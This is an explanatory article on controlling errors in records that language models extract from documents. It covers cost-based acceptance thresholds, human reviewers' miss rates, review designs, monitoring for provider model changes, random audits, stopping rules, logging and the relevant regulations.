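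In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, Gurram (2026) reports that a threshold meant to limit errors to 10% failed to do so in half of 40 random divisions of the receipts. Gurram traces part of this failure to errors clustering within receipts, which left the labelled fields with only about half as much information as their number suggested. When the same fields were used to fit both a flexible confidence score and its threshold, errors exceeded the limit in 95% of divisions. A team should therefore use one set of documents to build the score and another to choose the threshold.

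### The threshold rule

Suppose a value has probability *p* of being right. An error costs *L*, a review costs *c*, and the reviewer misses a share *r* of errors. Accepting the value without review has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*. Reviewing it costs *c*, plus the expected loss from an error that the reviewer misses, (1 − *p*)*rL*. Accepting is therefore cheaper when:

(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*L* < *c*

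The left side is the average loss that a review would prevent. If a wrong invoice total costs $500, a review costs $1, and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, the rule becomes (1 − *p*) × 0.8 × $500 < $1. The company should accept the total without review only if it is more than 99.75% likely to be right.

Lonkar derives a similar rule from the probability that a value is wrong after review, which also accounts for correct values that the reviewer makes wrong. These mistakes matter at high confidence, where nearly every value is already correct. If the reviewer makes one correct total in 1,000 wrong, each review adds about $0.50 of expected loss, and the threshold falls to about 99.63%.

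Critical fields need their own thresholds because errors in them cost more. The table applies the rule to four fields with invented losses, again assuming that a review costs $1 and the miss rate is 20%.

| Field | Loss from an error | Accept without review |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's fax number | $1 | Always |
| Payment reference | $20 | Above 93.75% |
| Invoice total | $500 | Above 99.75% |
| Bank account number | $50,000 | Above 99.9975% |

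A 99.75% confidence threshold for every field would waste money on fax numbers, where a $1 review prevents at most $0.80 of loss. It would also be too low for bank account numbers, where a value with 99.75% confidence still carries an expected loss of $125.

Separate thresholds can save work too. In the Bangladeshi system's full records, the long handwritten text about a plot's owners reached 0.99 confidence on only 0.6% of pages. A single threshold of 0.99 for the whole record would send nearly every page to full review. For the numeric fields alone, the same threshold accepted 51.1% of pages, and 98.9% of those had every number right. Staff can therefore check the owners' details carefully and give the numbers a quick look.

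The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, which is hard to establish when they are near 100%. To show that accepted totals are at least 99.75% right, a company would need to check about 1,200 independent fields and find no errors. For 99.9975%, it would need about 120,000. Most organisations should check every bank account number, ideally against one they already hold. A hospital may also be unable to put a dollar figure on a wrong dose. It can set a maximum error rate instead, or have someone check every dose.

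### When reviewers cannot keep up

Suppose an insurer's thresholds send 20,000 fields a day to review, and each takes 15 seconds to check, for a total of about 83 hours of work. Ten reviewers working seven hours each can check 16,800 fields, so the queue grows by 3,200 a day.

Telling the reviewers to hurry can reduce the number of errors they find. Suppose 20,000 fields are queued each day and 2% of them, or 400, are wrong. Reviewers who check 16,800 fields and catch 80% of the errors in them will find about 269. If they hurry through all 20,000 and catch only 60%, they will find 240.

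A better approach is to rank the fields by the loss that each minute of review would prevent, then work down the list. This has the same effect as raising *c* until the queue fits the time available. If raising it from $1 to $2 is enough, the threshold for invoice totals falls from 99.75% to 99.5%. Reviewers then skip totals between those two thresholds, each with an expected loss of $1 to $2 that a $1 review would have prevented. The insurer can add up these losses to see whether hiring another reviewer would save money.

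Lonkar's framework also requires the chosen threshold to keep the error rate for each type of critical field within its maximum. If no threshold can do this without giving reviewers more work than they can handle, the system does not qualify for automatic processing. The organisation then has to hire more reviewers, process fewer documents or improve the extraction. It should not relax the limits after seeing the test results.

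### How well reviewers catch errors

Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, compared filling in records by hand with reviewing values extracted by a model, using patient files at Mount Sinai in New York. A typical file had about 280 notes. Two residents, a fellow and a medical student each filled in records for ten patients by hand, and for ten others by reviewing values from MedGemma 3, an open model. When reviewing, they could see the quotation behind each value and open the full note with one click.

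| | By hand | Reviewing the model's values |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per patient | 9.4 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Values that matched the reference | 142 of 207 (68%) | 185 of 207 (89%) |

The gains were largest for details scattered across many notes. Neuse and colleagues suggest that people searching by hand stop at the first plausible value or overlook a mention.

The study doesn't show what share of MedGemma's errors the reviewers caught, because the reviewers' 89% and the 69.3% average for MedGemma alone cover different sets of variables. The model's average also counts three of its 12 variables as 0% because it never returned a value for them. It averaged 92.3% on the other nine.

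One clinician created the reference records, and some may be wrong. The paper gives two figures, 81% and 100%, for how often these records matched values that two reviewers had agreed on. The review screen also had no entry for values the model had missed, so reviewers could correct wrong values much more easily than omissions. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* likewise concludes that missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations.

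A trial at a children's emergency department gives more direct evidence of what doctors miss. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the trial's October 2026 preprint. Of the 117 children analysed, 58 received discharge documents that a model had drafted and a doctor had checked.

| Error in the draft | Number | Doctors caught | Doctors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
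| Statement that the patient's record did not support | 22 | 18 | 18% |
| Abbreviation expanded into the wrong words | 22 | 6 | 73% |

The numbers are small, but the gap is too wide to plausibly be chance. One likely reason is that a doctor who knows the patient notices an invented statement more easily than a wrong expansion, which appears where the doctor expects the right one. Many extraction errors, such as a net total in the gross field, also appear where the reader expects the correct value.

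Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so an edit doesn't prove that the doctor caught the draft's errors. No discrepancy in the final records was rated as seriously consequential.

With a miss rate of 73%, the threshold for the $500 invoice total falls from 99.75% to 99.27%. The company would review fewer totals because each review prevents less loss, and more errors would get through. Improving the review may therefore be worth more than adjusting the threshold.

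Reviewers can also remove useful information. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a South Korean study by Song, Park and colleagues, six emergency physicians edited a model's drafts of discharge notes. The urgent-care journal JUCM reports that the edited notes were better than notes written by hand, but slightly less complete than the unedited drafts (4.23 against 4.34 out of 5). The physicians may have made some of the cuts deliberately.

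#### A false diagnosis that a reviewer noticed

A reviewer can spot an error and still let it into the record. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reports that a healthy London man in his twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. His record contained a summary by Annie, a tool from Anima Health, dated around the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis.

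The summary described chest pain, probable angina from heart disease, and type 2 diabetes, and it listed drugs with their doses, but it didn't mention tonsillitis. It gave the hospital as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

Matthew Noble, a health service representative, said the staff member who checked the summary had noticed the mistake and started correcting it. They then got distracted and saved the original version. The error was discovered when a nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test.

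Better software could have made this error less likely, though Noble called it a one-off human error. Once a reviewer starts correcting a summary, the system could refuse to file the original until someone explicitly rejects the changes. It could also check the hospital's name against a list of real hospitals. Under the threshold rule, an error like this counts as missed even though the reviewer saw it, because the loss still occurs.

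Patients could also check the records. TNW's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* covers an August 2026 warning from the watchdog Healthwatch England about software that writes up consultations. It was often patients who noticed the software's errors, and the watchdog favours giving them their notes to check. Their check would come too late for errors that affect treatment the same day.

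### Ways to organise the review

The simplest design shows the model's value beside the page and asks the reviewer to confirm or correct it. This is quick, but it encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without proper scrutiny. In the Bangladeshi system's quick check, only about one page in 142 contains an error. A reviewer who confirmed every page without looking would be right 99.3% of the time, so their accuracy would reveal little about whether they were checking. Munim and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers start confirming pages without looking.

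A source-first design hides the model's value until the reviewer has read the page and typed their own, and software then compares the two. Neither Munim and colleagues nor Neuse and colleagues tested this order, but it would probably catch more errors. Suppose a model gets 1% of a million critical fields wrong, or 10,000 fields. A reviewer who sees the model's values first and misses 20% of the errors leaves 2,000 wrong values in the records. If the reviewer instead types each value independently and gets 3% wrong, both will be wrong on only 300 fields, and the comparison will still flag those where their answers differ.

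Source-first review requires someone to type a million values and settle about 39,000 disagreements, most of them caused by the reviewer's own mistakes. It also helps less if the person and the model both misread the same smudge. It therefore makes most sense for a few critical fields.

In a blind second reading, another person extracts the value without seeing the model's answer or the first reviewer's decision. This costs even more, but it suits the fields where errors cause the greatest losses. On a random sample, it can also show how many errors the first reviewer missed.

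Highlighting the evidence on the page saves the reviewer from searching for it, but it draws attention to the place the model chose. They also need easy access to the whole document, because a note on another page may replace the highlighted figure. An empty field has nothing to highlight, so the screen should show the pages where its value would normally appear.

Planted errors measure how closely reviewers check values. The software puts known wrong values into the queue and counts how many the reviewers miss. If they miss 20 of 100, the estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 29%. The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones. In the emergency department, a test using only invented statements would have given a miss rate of 18%, but doctors missed 73% of the wrong expansions. The software must also restore the right values before it releases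 any records.

Whichever design it uses, an organisation should log more than the number of corrections. Lonkar recommends counting machine errors that reviewers correct, machine errors they accept, correct values they change unnecessarily, and unclear cases they pass on. Counting the accepted errors and unnecessary changes requires a reliable answer to compare with, which planted errors or a blind second reading can provide.

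### Whether checking everything removes the saving

The University of Melbourne's *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?* argues that the promised productivity gains probably disappear if clinicians must carefully check every note. This objection is strong for notes of conversations, because checking a doubtful sentence could mean replaying a recording. Values extracted from a document are easier to check because the reviewer can see each one beside its source.

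In timing studies on documents, people saved a lot of time even when they looked at every value the model returned. Neuse and colleagues' reviewers took 62% less time per patient. In Munim and colleagues' test, four operators worked about three times as fast when they checked drafts as when they typed. On pages that got a full review, they were still 2.9 times as fast for index pages and 1.9 times as fast for full records. Fifty-nine of 60 checked index pages were entirely right, compared with 56 of 60 typed ones.

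The savings come mainly from less searching and typing, so they vary by field. At Mount Sinai, reviewers took a median of 0.22 minutes to check a diagnosis date and 1.08 minutes to find it by hand. The times for smoking history did not differ significantly. The objection therefore holds for values that a person can find as quickly as they can check. It would also be stronger if reviewers had to search all 280 notes for values the model had missed, a step the Mount Sinai timings don't include.

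Checking every value still takes a long time when there are many patients. At 3.6 minutes per patient, 100,000 patients would take 6,000 hours, compared with about 15,700 by hand. Accepting the half of the values with the highest confidence without review would save some of the 6,000 hours, but probably less than half, because those values tend to be the quickest to check.

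## Keeping the error rate known after launch

A test before launch measures one system on one set of documents, and both soon change. A supplier redesigns its invoice, a branch buys a new scanner, someone adds a line to the prompt, or the provider alters the model. To keep quoting an error rate, an organisation has to rerun its tests, check a random sample of accepted values, and decide in advance what it will do if the results get worse.

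### What changes, and who notices

| Change | Possible effect on the records |
|---|---|
| New supplier layout | Net totals appear in the gross field |
| New scanner | Cropping removes the last line, and due dates go missing |
| Edited prompt | A rule written for one supplier alters dates for the others |
| Retired model | The replacement makes different mistakes |
| Provider update | Any field may change, without notice |

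Provider updates are the hardest to notice because the provider can change a hosted model's weights, safety policies or serving software while the endpoint, the address that receives the customer's requests, stays the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts these updates with ordinary software components, which have version numbers and which a company can test before adopting.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often this happens. Every hour they sent the letter "x" to endpoints from ten providers, 189 in all, and asked for a single token back, together with the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the team averaged 24 readings and compared them with the next 24:

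*S* = (1/*k*) × Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Here *k* is the number of tokens, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the two periods. The team flagged a change only when *S* was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable because the weights are public. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change, although Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new server software, and a shift in probabilities doesn't show that answers got worse. But it costs only about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, so it's a good way to decide when to run a proper test.

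*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to detect model changes from the output text alone. This is useful because only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities. The method uses prompts for which the two most likely next tokens have almost equal probability, since a small change to the model then shifts how often each one appears.

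### Faults that testing missed

In August and early September 2025, three faults on Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's account. A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for a different context window, the amount of text a model can take in. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A wrong setting corrupted tokens as the model produced them, and a compiler bug disturbed the step that picks the most probable tokens.

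Anthropic says its own tests did not reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted by Willison in *Anthropic*). A model has less chance to recover when extracting records, because it can't use a later sentence to correct a wrong digit in an account number.

Customers also heard about the faults late. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), includes a 9 September notice of a bug that had affected some Sonnet 4 requests since 5 August. An insurer relying on such notices could have processed a month of claims before learning that some might be wrong.

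Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes similar complaints in spring 2026 to three product changes. One was an instruction in Claude Code's system prompt to keep most final answers to 100 words. Anthropic had found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing. After users complained, it ran a broader set of tests, found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it. The changes did not affect companies that called the models directly, but a company using Claude Code to extract records could have lost accuracy without changing its own setup.

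On 27 October, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected services, including its batch service. The first notice gave no cause and didn't describe how the answers might be worse, so a customer would have needed its own tests to find out whether its extracted records contained more errors.

### Rerunning a fixed test set

A fixed test set is a few hundred documents with reference records. The organisation reruns it before any change to the model, prompt, schema, OCR software or image settings goes live. If the model is hosted, the organisation should also run a small part of the set every day, because the provider may change something without notice.

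If each request in the routing error's worst hour had an independent 16% chance of going to the wrong server, a test run of thirty documents in that hour would have had a 99.5% chance of hitting the error at least once. For a fault that affects 1% of requests, the chance is only 26%. The test detects a fault only if an affected request also returns a wrong value, so a daily run catches large faults quickly but can miss small ones for weeks.

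When the organisation changes something itself, it should compare the old and new versions field by field. Suppose the old prompt gets 20 of 1,000 fields wrong and the new one gets 35 wrong. If these figures came from two separate samples, they would be only borderline evidence of a real difference. But both prompts read the same pages, so only the fields that one prompt got right and the other got wrong matter. If 20 fields became wrong and 5 became right, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. Errors that cluster within documents and ordinary variation between runs both weaken this evidence. Running the old prompt twice helps show how many fields change even when the prompt stays the same.

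The test set becomes less useful with age because engineers adjust prompts until they pass it, and because it contains no invoices from newer suppliers. New layouts should go into a separate group so that scores on the original documents stay comparable over time. When a provider announces that it will retire a model, the company can run both the old model and its replacement on the same live documents and have people check the values that differ. The company will also have to refit its confidence scores and thresholds using new labels.

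### Auditing accepted values

Only a random audit of live records can show the current error rate among values that nobody reviewed. Each month, a reviewer gets a random sample of accepted fields, including those accepted as empty, and reads each value from the page without seeing the model's answer. Sampling one field per document largely avoids the problem of clustered errors.

If an audit of 300 values finds no errors, the error rate is probably below about 1%. A bank that promises a rate of at most 0.1% needs to check about 3,000 values without finding an error. At 300 values a month, that takes ten months, and the result is an average over the whole period. If the provider replaced the model in the sixth month, about half of the checks apply to the old model. Checking 3,000 values every month would take about 19 hours at the speed of Ferguson and colleagues' annotators, which is a modest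 amount of work to support such a strict promise.

A single error doesn't prove that the bank has broken its promise. The table shows the chance of finding errors among 300 independent values.

| True error rate | At least one error | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 44% | 19% |
| 1% | 95% | 80% | 58% |

The bank could therefore investigate after two errors and stop automatic acceptance after three. In about one month in 280, this rule would stop a system that has exactly the permitted error rate. But in 42% of months it would let a system with ten times that rate continue, and only a larger sample would fix that.

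### Control limits, stopping and reprocessing

A control limit is the edge of a measure's normal variation, often set at three standard deviations from its average. Limits on empty fields are especially useful because software can count empty fields in every record without any human checking. Suppose an accounts department processes 10,000 invoices a day, and 6% normally have no due date. If invoices were independent, the limits would be:

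6% ± 3 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 10,000) = 5.3% to 6.7%

If a new scanner starts cropping the last line and the error rate rises to 9%, the department can see it the same day. Real invoices arrive in batches from the same suppliers, so limits based on the observed variation between days will be wider and more realistic. Separate counts for each scanner and large supplier help the department find the cause.

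A fall in the empty-field rate below its lower limit deserves the same attention as a rise above the upper one. Better scans may have made more dates legible, or an updated model may be guessing dates that the old one left blank. Misread digits don't change the empty-field rate, so these limits can't replace the audit.

The organisation should write its stopping rules before it needs them, because a team with a growing backlog has an incentive to explain away a bad result. The rules might require human review of all values in the affected fields after any one of these events: a failed run on the test set, three audit errors or one wrong bank account number. The team can also return to the previous version of the model or prompt if it is still available.

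The team uses the repaired system to reprocess every document handled since the system last passed a test. One or two days of records may be suspect if the test runs daily, or a whole month if it runs monthly. The team keeps both the old and new results and has people check the fields where they differ. For critical fields, it should also check a sample where the results agree. A new extraction must never overwrite a value that a reviewer has corrected. Anyone who has already used a wrong value, such as a pharmacy or a lender, needs to receive the right one.

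### Correcting totals drawn from imperfect records

A hospital that only wants to know how many patients have a condition can correct the total without finding every wrong record. Suppose a model flags 10% of patients, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. The flagged share consists of true cases that the model found and healthy patients whom it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

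Solving for the prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.10 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.07/0.87 = 8.0%

Of 10,000 patients, about 805 have the condition. The model correctly flags 724 of them, misses 81, and wrongly flags 276 others, for a total of 1,000 flagged.

The corrected prevalence depends heavily on the specificity. It would be 5.9% at a specificity of 95% and 10.1% at 99%. If the hospital estimated the specificity from 500 healthy patients, the estimate could vary by chance from about 95.5% to 98.5%, which gives a prevalence between 6.4% and 9.6%. The formula can even give a negative prevalence, usually because the specificity came from a different kind of patient or document.

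Amounts and dates have no sensitivity or specificity. Prediction-powered inference, a method that statisticians introduced in 2023, works for these too. It averages the model's outputs over the whole archive, then uses a small checked sample to estimate how far that average is off:

estimated mean = (1/*N*) × Σ *f*ᵢ + (1/*n*) × Σ (*y*ⱼ − *f*ⱼ)

Here *f* is the extracted value and *y* is the true value. The first sum covers the *N* unchecked documents, and the second covers the *n* documents in a checked random sample.

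Suppose an insurer has 100,000 unchecked invoices with an average extracted total of $412. In a checked sample of 400, the extracted totals are $9 too high on average, so the estimate is $403. Its standard error is:

√(variance of *f* / *N* + variance of (*y* − *f*) / *n*)

If invoice totals have a standard deviation of $300 and the model's errors have a standard deviation of $40, the standard error is √(0.9 + 4), or about $2.20, which gives a 95% interval of about $4 either way. The 400 checked invoices alone would give $29 either way, because invoice totals vary much more than the model's errors do. If the errors varied more than the totals, the method would make the estimate worse.

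Rare, very large errors can make the method fail. If the model reads one invoice in 10,000 as a thousand times too large, the average total rises by about $41. A sample of 400 has a 96% chance of containing no such error, so the insurer would probably miss it and report a narrow interval around the wrong figure. The insurer should therefore check every unusually large amount first and apply the formula to the rest.

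### What to store with each value

A patient may dispute a dose five years after a model copied it from a letter. The hospital can then explain the value only from its log, which should contain these items:

| Item | What it establishes later |
|---|---|
| Source image as it arrived, and the pages the model received | What the page showed, and whether the model had all of it |
| Evidence location | Where the model found the value |
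| Prompt and schema | Which definition the model was following |
| Exact model version, settings and time | Whether a known fault or update affects the record |
| Raw output | Whether the model or the conversion step made the error |
| Reviewer's action | Who confirmed or changed the value, when, and what it was before |

A model's name does not always identify its version. From 6 August 2026, ChatGPT used a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol while OpenAI's coding tool Codex continued with the earlier one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) distinguishes the two by month of release. An auditor could not tell from a log that contains only "GPT-5.6 Sol" which version had processed a document.

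The log should also keep the confidence score, the threshold in use and the result of each automatic check, because these show why nobody reviewed a value. New entries should not replace old ones, so if a reviewer changes 5 mg to 7 mg, the log keeps both doses.

### What the rules require in late 2026

American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", so it has no specific requirements for records that a language model extracts. Under the guidance, each bank's own risk management should determine the controls for such tools. The guidance still covers a conventional credit model that uses extracted incomes, and it lists the quality of a model's inputs among the sources of risk. It sets no enforceable standards even for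 the models it covers, though regulators can act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. KPMG (2026) notes that the agencies also plan to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative models.

*Real-World Data* (2024), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers drug studies that use health records. It defines reliable data as accurate, complete and traceable. Data are traceable if someone can establish where they came from and how they reached the health record or insurance claim, for example through an audit trail. The FDA asks companies to submit a study's protocol before they begin, along with their quality-control procedures and the results of any validation studies. These are recommendations, and a company may use another approach that satisfies the law. The agency's guidance on AI, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support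 Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), was published as a draft and is also not legally binding.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a binding European law, an organisation must keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. It must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, and it must be able to show that it complies. The regulation sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require a particular log. But when an organisation corrects a record, it must normally tell everyone to whom it disclosed the old one, which is difficult unless it has recorded who received the data. The regulation also forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, so a hospital needs a retention period for the page images and raw outputs as well as for the record.
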